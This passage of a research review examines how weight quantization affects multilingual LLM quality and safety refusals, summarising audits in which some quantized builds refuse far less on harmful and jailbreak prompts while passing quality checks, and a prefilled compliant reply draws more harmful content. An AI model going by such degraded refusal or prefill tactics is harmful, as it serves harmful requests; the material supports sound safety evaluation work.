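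Something other than script may also explain the larger losses. All five Latin-script languages in the Command tests are Indo-European and none of the other four is, so the comparison cannot separate script from language family. The amount of training text differs too. Cohere did not release its training mixture, so Marchisio and colleagues used mC4, a public multilingual web collection, as a proxy. It has 26 gigabytes of Korean, 39 of Chinese and 57 of Arabic, against 146 to 433 for the Latin-script languages. Text volume accounted for 24% of the variation in loss between languages with 8-bit weights and 63% in the column-wise 4-bit build. Japanese, with 164 gigabytes, is the one language that could help to separate volume from script, and its results are mixed. It lost about as much as Italian (162 gigabytes) in the column-wise build of Command R+, but 2.3% against Italian's 0.1% in Command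 R with GPTQ.

On the three tests that could be run in English, Command R+ with 4-bit GPTQ lost more in English (2.0%) than in the other languages on average (1.5%). Command R lost less in English (1.2% against 5.2%), and nearly all of that difference came from mathematics.

English calibration text cannot fully explain the larger losses in non-Latin scripts, because the Aya models showed them even with NF4, which uses no calibration text. Another possible cause is the model's uncertainty. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) suggest that quantization does the most damage on items where the full model was already unsure, which would include many items in its weaker languages. The vocabulary may also matter. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) counted the tokens that a model can no longer produce once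 quantized. In a multilingual Qwen vocabulary, only 266 of the 3,827 lost tokens that belonged to a language were Latin.

Later studies of other models only partly support the 2024 finding. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found the largest 3-bit losses in non-Latin scripts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, found no loss specific to Chinese at 4 bits, but at 3 bits one of the two models lost about twice as much in Chinese as in English. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, found no significant difference between calibration languages, but they tested only English and Norwegian, which both use the Latin script.

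### Losses by task

Losses depended more on the task than on the script. After 4-bit GPTQ, Command R lost 13.1% on mathematics, 2.0% on exam questions and 1.9% on translation out of English, while its ability to stay in the user's language hardly changed. The mathematics losses did not follow script, at 17.3% in Chinese, 16.7% in German, 11.5% in Japanese and 9.0% in French. The larger Command R+ lost only 2.9% on the same test, so larger models seem to lose less.

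Relative changes can mislead when a model starts from a low score. The 8-billion-weight Aya model solved 12.8% of the Japanese mathematics problems at full precision and 7.2% at 4 bits, a relative loss of 43.8% but a difference of only 14 problems out of 250. In Chinese, the same 4-bit build solved eight more problems than the full-precision model, improving from 32.8% to 36.0%. Marchisio and colleagues ran the Aya tests only once each, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

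They also report that quantization sometimes helps. Their main example is Command R with 8-bit weights and activations, which gained 1.3% on average. Most of that gain comes from one test, in which the user writes in English and asks for a reply in another language. The share of replies that stayed in the requested language rose from 66.5% to 68.9%. The 1.3% average excludes mathematics, where the same build lost 5.5%. With mathematics included, the average gain is 0.2%.

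### The Japanese result

The study's best-known figure is the gap in Japanese, where a 1.7% average drop on automatic tests corresponded to a 16.0% drop according to human raters. Both numbers describe Command R+ with 4-bit GPTQ. The 1.7% is an average of six changes:

| Japanese test | Full precision | 4-bit GPTQ | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.0 | 58.0 | −7.9 |
| Exam questions | 64.4 | 62.8 | −2.5 |
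| Translation into Japanese | 33.1 | 33.9 | +2.6 |
| Translation out of Japanese | 29.5 | 29.3 | −0.7 |
| Replying in Japanese to Japanese | 98.6 | 97.4 | −1.2 |
| Replying in Japanese when asked in English | 93.1 | 92.8 | −0.3 |

The average hides a large loss in mathematics behind tests that barely moved and one that improved.

The 16.0% drop is a relative fall in win rate, so it does not show that the damage was nine times worse than the benchmarks suggested. On the hard internal prompts, raters preferred the quantized reply in 42.0% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is 16% below the 50% expected from two equally good models. A win rate measures how often raters prefer a reply, not by how much. If every quantized reply were slightly but visibly worse, the drop would be 100%.

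Some of the gap is probably real, because the tests measure different things. An exam question requires only a one-letter answer, and any reply in the right language passes a Language Confusion test, however poor it is. The internal prompts required full answers to difficult requests, where a wrong step or an awkward sentence is visible. Mathematics, the benchmark most similar to those prompts, also showed the largest loss.

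Chance may account for some of it as well. With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about four points, so 42.0% is only about two standard errors below even. These are the win rates of the 4-bit GPTQ build, where 50 means parity:

| Language | Human raters, hard prompts | Human raters, Dolly prompts | GPT-4, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.7 | 45.3 | 44.8 |
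| Spanish | 47.7 | 49.3 | 41.7 |
| Japanese | 42.0 | 51.3 | 42.4 |
| Korean | 47.7 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| English | 46.3 | 45.0 | not tested |

On the Dolly prompts, Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantized model. On the hard prompts, GPT-4's ratings matched the human raters' preference for Japanese, while the reward model scored the two versions equally. Korean raters liked the 8-bit version of Command R+ less than the 4-bit one on the hard prompts (44.0% against 47.7%), which is hard to explain except as noise.

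The human ratings don't support the claim that non-Latin scripts lose more. On the hard prompts, the quantized model won an average of 44.7% of comparisons in French and Spanish and 44.9% in Japanese and Korean. French had a slightly lower win rate than Japanese, even though it lost only 0.3% on the automatic benchmarks. The ratings are evidence that 4-bit quantization did some damage in every language rated, including English, and that the benchmarks mostly missed it.

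Automatic scores may sometimes overstate the damage from compression. Ahia and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from small translation models for Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. The automatic translation score fell by roughly 2–8%, but human raters showed no clear preference for the uncompressed models.

### From quality to refusal

Marchisio and colleagues did not measure refusal or harmful replies. They cite work on multilingual jailbreaks, including the MultiJail paper, only as a reason to care about languages that developers neglect. Using the study as evidence that quantized models are less safe outside English therefore requires an assumption that it did not test.

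A quantized model that scores lower on benchmarks does not necessarily refuse less reliably. Refusing is easier than solving a mathematics problem because the model only has to recognize the request and write a short stock reply, so a model could lose a tenth of its mathematics score and refuse exactly as before. It could also keep its benchmark scores but respond differently to requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Proskurina and colleagues' finding about items the model is unsure of makes such changes more likely in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, where refusal was least stable at full precision, but it does not show whether the model would refuse more or less often.

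When quality does collapse, the model most likely neither refuses nor helps, as with Llama's Korean replies after GPTQ. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found a related effect in eight models with fewer than two billion weights. At 4 bits, harmful compliance labeled by two human annotators rose only about half to two-thirds as much as non-refusal measured by a keyword detector.

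Quality scores are still useful for checking whether a loss of capability explains a change in safety behavior. At 4 bits, the smaller Aya model lost 17.1% of its Korean reading comprehension score, compared with 4.2% in English. If its share of safe responses in Korean had also fallen, the first explanation to check would have been that it had become worse at Korean.

The study mostly leaves out the languages with the weakest refusal. Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are in MultiJail but are not among the 23 languages the Aya models officially support. Marchisio and colleagues expected larger losses in languages with little or no training text, but did not test this.

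## Low-bit tests on translation, multiple-choice questions and Bangla

Newer tests separate the effect of script from that of the amount of training text better than the 2024 study did. They include Japanese, which has a non-Latin script but plenty of training text, and Zulu and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet but have very little. Some go down to 2 bits. In most of the newer tests, the amount of training text predicts the loss from quantization better than script does, but Bengali and Malayalam often lose more than that would suggest.

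### Translation at 2 bits

Marie and Fujita tested translation between English and 55 other languages, in both directions, with five models of 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights. They used four quantization methods: AWQ, bitsandbytes NF4, GGUF and AutoRound, which uses calibration text to learn whether to round each weight up or down. Only GGUF and AutoRound had 2-bit versions.

Marie and Fujita scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. It takes the source sentence, the model's translation and a human reference translation, and predicts how a person would rate the model's translation. They warn that the score is useful for ranking systems on one language pair, but that its absolute value means little and averages across languages are invalid. COMET can also give high scores to empty output or to text still in the source language. A loss of five points in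 Bengali may therefore not equal a loss of five points in Polish, and only large differences between languages mean much.

They therefore discuss six languages separately. The table gives COMET scores for translation from English at full precision, with the change after 2-bit GGUF quantization in parentheses.

| Model | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
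| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.4 (−11.0) | 74.2 (−8.0) | 64.7 (−16.5) | 50.1 (−19.3) | 35.9 (−12.2) | 27.3 (+3.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 (−2.0) | 80.8 (−1.6) | 78.6 (−6.1) | 76.1 (−16.2) | 57.9 (−17.3) | 42.0 (−4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 (−8.9) | 77.7 (−4.3) | 78.0 (−11.2) | 75.6 (−29.4) | 57.9 (−18.6) | 45.5 (−10.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1 (−1.1) | 81.7 (−1.2) | 81.8 (−3.7) | 80.0 (−5.3) | 65.4 (−9.3) | 54.9 (−10.9) |
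| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.6 (−1.4) | 81.0 (−1.2) | 82.9 (−1.9) | 80.9 (−2.0) | 67.6 (−4.4) | 67.5 (−8.8) |

Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points in Japanese and French and about 17 in Bengali and Malayalam. Script does not seem to be the main cause, because Japanese lost about as much as French in this model and less than Polish, which uses the Latin alphabet, in all five models. In the two largest models, Zulu lost the most, and in Llama-3.3-70B it lost twice as much as Malayalam from almost the same starting score.

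Marie and Fujita describe a "strong inverse-performance law", in which languages with the lowest starting scores lose the most. The two largest models roughly follow it. The smaller ones don't, because Zulu starts lowest in all of them and loses less than Bengali or Malayalam. Part of the reason is probably that their Zulu scores were too low to fall much further. A 2-bit AutoRound build of Qwen3-1.7B scored between 24.5 and 34.8 in all six languages, which is probably close to the score for nonsense output. The full-precision model's Zulu score of 27.3 is in that range, so it could hardly translate into Zulu even before quantization, and its 3.9-point gain afterward isn't meaningful.

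Starting scores also don't explain Bengali's larger losses. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali began only 2.5 points below Polish but lost 10 points more. In Llama-3.1-8B, it began 2.4 points below and lost 18 more. Bengali has far less training text than Polish and usually needs more tokens per word, and this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

The Japanese result depends on the method. With AutoRound at 2 bits, Qwen3-8B lost 38.7 points in Japanese, 28.9 in Polish and 16.9 in French. With the same method, the larger Qwen3-32B lost 6.0 points in Japanese, slightly less than it lost in French. COMET may also miss damage that readers would notice, as the automatic tests in the 2024 study seem to have done.

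### Translation into English at 4 bits

At 4 bits, most losses were small. Translating out of English with GGUF, Qwen3-8B lost no more than 1.5 points in any of the six languages. Llama-3.1-8B translating into English was a clear exception:

| Method | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.3 | 81.6 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
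| GGUF | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −4.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| AWQ | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −9.3 | −1.4 |
| NF4 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −7.7 | −9.7 | −2.1 |
| AutoRound | −1.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −11.2 | −4.7 | −1.4 |

Meta officially supports only French among these six languages, yet the losses in Japanese, Polish and Zulu were about 2 points or less. Bengali and Malayalam lost between 3 and 11 points. Zulu again had the lowest starting score and avoided the largest losses, but this time its starting score was well above what nonsense output would get. As with the Aya models, the losses appeared even with NF4, so English calibration text is not the only cause.

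The Bengali losses were also erratic. Llama's 2-bit GGUF build scored 70.2 on Bengali, higher than the 4-bit build's 68.0. In a separate experiment with the same model, Marie and Fujita added chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the reference. Bengali chrF fell from 32.6 at full precision to 18.7 in the 4-bit build but rose to 34.3 in the 2-bit build. COMET fell only from 72.4 to 67.5 between full precision and 4 bits, so it may have understated how badly the 4-bit build translated. Marie and Fujita ran each test once, and something specific to the 4-bit build seems a likelier cause of its low scores than the number of bits alone.

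The direction of translation matters for refusal, because the model has to read a request before it can refuse it. The 2-bit GGUF build of Qwen3-8B got much worse at writing Bengali than at reading it, losing 16.2 COMET points when translating into Bengali but only 2.3 when translating from it. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite at 4 bits, losing 1.0 to 2.6 points when translating into Bengali and 4.0 to 11.2 when translating from it. COMET points do not compare exactly across directions. The test set was also designed for translation out of English, so its non-English side is translated text, which tends to be simpler. Even so, the two models differ by too much for the scoring alone to explain.

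### Exam questions in eight languages

The translation tests always pair English with another language, so they don't test English alone. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares four small chat models at full precision and with 4-bit NF4 quantization in eight languages, including English. The models were Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 2 and 4 billion weights, all with step-by-step thinking turned off.

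The main test was the short version of MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. It has 588 scored questions per language (*MMLU-ProX*, 2025). Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after quantization.

| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
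| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Japanese | 49.2 → 44.2 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
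| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

The most striking result is in Russian, where Qwen 3.5 2B fell from 23.6% to 7.5%. Both Gemma models lost only 6 or 7 points. Soualhi attributes the difference to the model family and suggests that Qwen's tokenizer breaks Russian words into more pieces. But the larger Qwen model scored slightly higher in Russian after quantization, though within the margin of error. If the two Qwen models share a tokenizer, as the Qwen2.5 models do, the tokenizer cannot be the main cause.

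With ten options, guessing would give about 59 correct answers out of 588, with a standard deviation of about 7. The quantized model scored slightly below that, at about 44, most likely because many of its replies did not name an option. Soualhi's logs support this, since the models that scored below chance were producing other tokens. The 7.5% score therefore doesn't measure how much of its Russian ability the model kept. On Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, the same build scored 70% on questions originally written in Russian, down from 76% at full precision. With about 100 questions, that drop is within noise.

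The same problem occurs in Hindi without any quantization. The full-precision Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% on the Hindi exam questions and 85% on the native Hindi part of Global PIQA. A model that could not read Hindi would not reach 85%, so it probably failed to answer the exam in the required form. Borgersen and Goodwin avoided this in their own test by forcing the model to pick a valid option, though they note that this could inflate the weaker builds' scores.

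Soualhi also argues that quantization disrupts the internal step in which models translate questions into English before reasoning about them. The main evidence is that Qwen 3.5 4B's accuracy in Swahili fell from 42.7% to 31.1% on translated Global PIQA questions but only from 74% to 73% on native ones. The translated score was already below the 50% expected from guessing, so the fall may again reflect invalid answers.

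Comparisons between languages are more informative where the model starts well above 10%. Three of the four models start that high in Swahili, and all three lost more in Swahili than in Japanese, although the differences were small (5.5 points against 5.0, 7.1 against 5.8, and 7.0 against 3.9). Each loss has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so this is only weak evidence that training text explains the losses better than script does. Gemma 4 E4B lost the most in Arabic, 11.4 points, while the smaller E2B lost 0.7 there. Neither script nor training text explains why two models from one family differ so much.

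Larger models did not always lose fewer points either. On average, the 2-billion-weight Qwen model lost 8.3 points and the 4-billion-weight one lost 2.3, but Gemma 4 E2B lost 3.3 and the larger E4B lost 5.9. As in the 2024 study, subjects that need several steps of reasoning lost the most. Averaged over models and languages, chemistry and physics lost about 7.5 points, compared with about 3.7 for law and psychology.

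### Bangla at 8 bits

Bengali, also called Bangla, is worth testing on its own because of its large translation losses. Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared full-precision and 8-bit models on five Bangla tests covering exam questions (MMLU), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA and PIQA), elementary science (OpenBookQA) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They chose each answer by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the options, so the models never had to write Bangla and could not give an invalid reply.

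| Test | Guessing | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 36.9 → 23.3 | 35.8 → 33.3 | 44.0 → 44.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 44.0 → 18.8 | 43.3 → 43.2 | 45.1 → 45.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 58.4 → 26.8 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 54.5 → 54.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 64.1 → 49.7 | 55.9 → 56.4 | 61.7 → 61.8 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 53.9 → 50.9 | 91.4 → 90.7 | 85.4 → 85.4 |

In the headline result, GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, lost 57.4% of its CommonsenseQA score, or 25.2 points. After quantization, the model scored about as well as guessing on all five tests. Hossain and colleagues say its BoolQ score held up, but that score was only 3.9 points above guessing at full precision.

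The comparison also does not isolate quantization, because the 8-bit build came from a different model. Its uploader, groxaxo, lists the original model as ShiningValiant3 and the tool as LLM Compressor in *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16*, although Hossain and colleagues call the build a GGUF file. Valiant Labs made ShiningValiant3 from GPT-OSS-20B, according to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3*. The 57% loss therefore combines the effects of rounding and Valiant Labs' changes. Since 8-bit rounding barely affected the other two families, a faulty build or a problem loading it is a more likely explanation than rounding for a fall to chance on every test.

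The other two models' results are easier to interpret. Qwen stayed within 0.6 points of its full-precision scores. Llama lost 2.5 points on MMLU and 0.7 or less on the other tests, although Hossain and colleagues write that it lost less than one point on every test. With 729 MMLU questions, 2.5 points is about one standard error. The claim that quantization hurts reasoning more than reading comprehension depends almost entirely on the GPT-OSS build's results.

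Hossain and colleagues found that 8-bit GPTQ did little harm to Bangla in two ordinary models. They did not run the tests in English, so we cannot tell from their results whether quantization harmed Bangla more than English. The small loss at 8 bits fits the 2024 study, in which the script gap appeared mostly at 4 bits, and the translation results, in which Bangla got worse at 4 and 2 bits.

### Training text, script and the vocabulary

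In these tests, the amount of training text in a language predicted its losses from quantization somewhat better than its script did. Japanese usually lost about as much performance as French or Polish, or less, and the largest models lost the most in Zulu, which uses the Latin script. Script probably still matters because it affects tokenization, particularly in Bengali and Malayalam, which have limited training text and long token sequences.

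The two causes can look alike, as they do when quantization makes some tokens impossible to produce. In Qwen2.5 the lost tokens are mostly non-Latin, and *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* traces their loss to how rarely they appeared in training. Rare tokens have short, similar rows in the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for each token, and rounding makes some of those rows identical. The typical row length was 0.30 for Thai tokens, compared with 0.42 for Korean, 0.47 for Chinese and 0.46 for the whole vocabulary. Rounding the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to 8 bits removed 550 of 2,550 Thai tokens but no Korean or Japanese ones. Here a non-Latin script is mainly a sign that many tokens got little training.

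The missing tokens don't explain the losses in quality, at least at 8 bits. On the Belebele reading test, the same model scored 32.1% in Thai at full precision and 35.3% with the quantized output layer. Across 32 million positions of Wikipedia text in 34 languages, none of the missing tokens was the correct next token.

### What the losses predict for refusal

If refusal followed general ability, 8-bit models would refuse about as often as the originals in every language. At 4 bits, the extra loss outside English would be small in most large models and uneven in small ones. Below 4 bits, it would be largest in languages with little training text, and Japanese would behave more like French than like Bengali. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* reports a similar pattern in perplexity at 3 bits, with losses two to four times larger outside English. Al Hakim and colleagues found that, on average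 across five quantization methods, scores on harmful requests changed less in English than in other languages, but the size of a change does not show whether models became more willing to help.

A general loss of ability could reduce harmful compliance as well as refusal, because a useful answer to a harmful request can run to several hundred tokens, much longer than a stock refusal. If rounding gave the model a 0.5% chance of going off track at each token, a 15-token refusal would stay on track 93% of the time and a 300-token answer only 22%. The safe share would then fall a little, the unsafe share would fall a lot and the invalid share would rise.

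Quantization is more likely to increase harmful compliance when it weakens the model's recognition of harm but leaves its writing intact. Harmful requests in many lower-resource languages already score low on the direction that triggers refusal, so a small further drop could be enough to prevent a refusal. The translation results suggest that quantization can damage reading more than writing, or the reverse, in the same language. Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits lost more when reading Bengali than when writing it, so it might miss the harm in a request and still write a usable answer. The 2-bit GGUF build of Qwen3-8B could still read Bengali well but wrote it badly, so it would be more likely to refuse or to produce a garbled reply.

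## English-only audits of refusal in quantized models

Even in English, studies disagree about how quantization affects refusal. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports weaker safety with every quantization technique it covers. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) assessed 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. Quantization could weaken safety in these tests too, but no method was consistently best across benchmarks, bit widths and models. Two audits from 2026 help explain why the results vary. Kadadekar compared many builds and found large losses of refusal in some. Kaya studied fewer models more closely and found that 4-bit rounding can increase or decrease refusal.

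### Refusal losses that quality scores miss

People who prepare a quantized model often check its output quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good quality scores can justify skipping the safety test. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. Each model has a series of GGUF builds down to 2 bits and a 4-bit GPTQ build, and five also have a 4-bit AWQ build. Kadadekar compared each build with the same model at full precision or, if that was missing, at the highest precision available.

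For quality, the audit used BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text, together with word overlap and coherence. For refusal, it used AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests in English. Kadadekar defined a "hidden-danger" combination as one that meets two conditions:

- quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline, or is higher than the baseline;
- refusal is at least 10 points below the baseline.

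Nine combinations of model and quantization method showed a large drop in refusal with little or no loss in BERTScore, so someone who looked only at quality would probably approve them. In Llama-3.2-1B with AWQ, BERTScore rose 8.3 points while refusal fell 61.8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, BERTScore fell 0.8 points and refusal fell 22.7. In a 2-bit GGUF build of Qwen2.5-7B, BERTScore rose 2.4 points and refusal fell 12.3.

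Most of the large losses came from AWQ and GPTQ. The last column gives the largest change in refusal, up or down, in any build of each format, as scored by a judge model.

| Format | Builds | Hidden-danger builds | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
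| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

At Q4_K_M, a common choice for laptops, refusal changed by less than 3 points in all six models. AWQ and GPTQ builds also store 4-bit weights, so the number of bits explains little here.

Whether safety scores rose or fell with quality scores depended on the model. Kadadekar calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure within each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative one in at least one other. BERTScore and refusal, for example, were positively correlated in three models and negatively correlated in the other three.

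The measured drop in refusal depends on how refusals are counted. The audit used both a text pattern for refusal phrases and a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the two counts differed by 65 points, far more than quantization changed refusal in any GGUF build. The 3-bit hidden-danger build, Llama-3.2-1B, lost 13.6 points on the measure that Kadadekar used for the rule, but no 3-bit build changed by more than 8.2 points according to the judge. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are too large to be explained by the choice of measure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with Gemma on 91% of those to AdvBench, and none of the hidden-danger combinations changed category.

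Kadadekar's judge had no label for incoherent replies, so the audit does not show how many of the lost refusals became harmful compliance. Abbas and colleagues estimated this for their eight small models on the 520 AdvBench requests, using human labels to correct the automatic ones. At 4 bits, refusal fell 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose 2.6. At 8 bits, the rates moved slightly toward more refusal. These estimates assume the automatic labels are equally reliable at every bit width.

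Something besides rounding may have contributed to the largest losses. Rounding the weights should not improve a model, yet Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software. If the programs formatted the conversation differently, that might have made the model refuse less, and the audit does not rule this out.

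In builds that refused less, the remaining refusals also opened in more varied ways and ran longer. In Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, the share of refusals that used the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Kadadekar combined four such features into a screening score. It flagged all nine hidden-danger builds and one near miss for safety testing, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds low risk. However, the score's weights and cutoff came from the same builds, and Kadadekar advises recalculating them for non-English prompts. The audit includes no non-English prompts and no model above 7 billion parameters.

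Larger models can also lose refusals without failing a quality check. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the cache in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. The cache stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far. At low bit widths, refusal dropped abruptly without a matching change in perplexity. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose only 3%. Because they rounded the cache and not the weights, their result is indirect evidence about the builds in the table.

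### Changes that cancel out at 8 bits

Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding changes refusal by more than a harmless change to the weights would, giving the same English prompts to Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and quantized copies of each. The 8-bit copies served as the control. Their individual verdicts sometimes differed from the originals', but the overall refusal rate barely moved.

Verdicts change easily because the models always chose the most probable next token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and change the verdict in either direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the verdict changed on about 54 of 562 prompts, but the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 points, or about 4 prompts, so roughly 29 replies became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful. Kaya ran 100 prompts twice through the original weights and got identical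 text each time, in both models checked, so the software did not cause the changes.

Ordinary use produces at least as many changes. Chat services usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. When Kaya ran the original models this way, two runs of the same weights differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Kaya therefore used the McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, to check whether labels changed more often in one direction than the other. The test ignores prompts whose label stayed the same and compares the remaining changes with the even split expected by chance. A 4-bit build that changed 60 labels, 30 each way, would show no effect, while one that changed 40 labels in the same direction would show a clear one.

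### Fewer compliant replies from 4-bit Llama

The clearest shift was toward refusal, in Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusal training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Of the prompts whose label changed, 54 went from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance. The 8-bit copy complied 1.3 points less often than the original, a difference within chance.

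Kaya first saw the effect on 200 other prompts and held these 400 back to check it. Chance tends to exaggerate effects that stand out in a first look. On the held-out prompts, Llama's fall shrank from 14.5 points to 10.3, and Qwen3-4B's rise in compliance shrank from 10.0 points to 3.8. The 3.8-point rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The 4-bit Llama did not become better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2% on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but stayed at about 17% on ordinary safe requests. The model seems to react more strongly to jailbreak style, whether or not the request is harmful, though Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory.

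In a separate test, Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B then gave harmful content more often than the original, by 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 using human labels. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

### The pattern of the rounding error

These shifts have two possible explanations. A model might shift in the same direction under any disturbance of a given size, or the direction might depend on which weights rounding raises and which it lowers. To distinguish them, Kaya built copies with artificial errors of the same size.

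The rounding error E is the rounded weight minus the original weight W. The three weights in the first section were 0.70, −0.33 and 0.04, and 4-bit rounding turned them into 0.70, −0.30 and 0.00. The errors are therefore 0, +0.03 and −0.04. The altered copies would look like this:

| Copy | Formula | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | W | 0.70, −0.33, 0.04 |
| 4-bit rounding | W + E | 0.70, −0.30, 0.00 |
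| Reversed error | W − E | 0.70, −0.36, 0.08 |
| Half error | W + ½E | 0.70, −0.315, 0.02 |
| Double error | W + 2E | 0.70, −0.27, −0.04 |
| Shuffled error | errors in a new order | 0.66, −0.33, 0.07 |

The shuffled copy has exactly the same errors as the rounded one, but on different weights. Kaya shuffled errors within groups of 64 weights, and also made copies with random errors drawn from a bell curve and scaled to the same size. Kaya made three shuffled copies and three random ones for each of the two models that had shown a shift. The table gives the results for Llama on the held-out jailbreak prompts.

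| Copy | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | +3.7 |
| Half error | −5.8 |
| Double error | −17.8 |
| Shuffled errors | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Both the pattern and the size of the error mattered. The real build complied about 10 points less often, while the six shuffled and random copies averaged a change of −1.1 points and the reversed error raised compliance slightly. From the reversed error to the doubled one, compliance fell almost linearly, by about 7 points per unit of E. Rounding to 8 bits makes errors about 17 times smaller, so an error with the same pattern at that size would shift compliance by less than half a point, which is consistent with the 8-bit control.

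The control results are less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The reversed error's effect was not significant on its own, and the three shuffled copies averaged almost half the shift caused by the real error. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not reverse when the error does. In Qwen2.5-3B, the copies showed the same pattern with the signs swapped. Harmful replies rose with the real error, did not rise on average with the shuffled and random errors, and fell with the reversed error.

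Likelihood checks, which measure how probable a model finds a known text, may not detect changes in compliance. The copy with half the error lost an average of 0.005 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log probability), which a perplexity test would probably miss, yet it complied 5.8 points less often. Conversely, MXFP4, a 4-bit format, lost the most likelihood of any working build but did not change how often Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful replies.

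Neither audit found a measurement inside the model that predicts which builds will change. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, the refusal direction was almost exactly the same as in the original (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical). The neurons that react most to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but in safe and dangerous builds alike. Kaya measured how far each model's activations lay along the refusal direction just before it replied. The 4-bit error moved them toward more refusal in Llama and less in Qwen2.5-3B, as expected, but some builds with almost the same movement behaved like the original.

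### Why the audits disagree about Llama-3.2-3B

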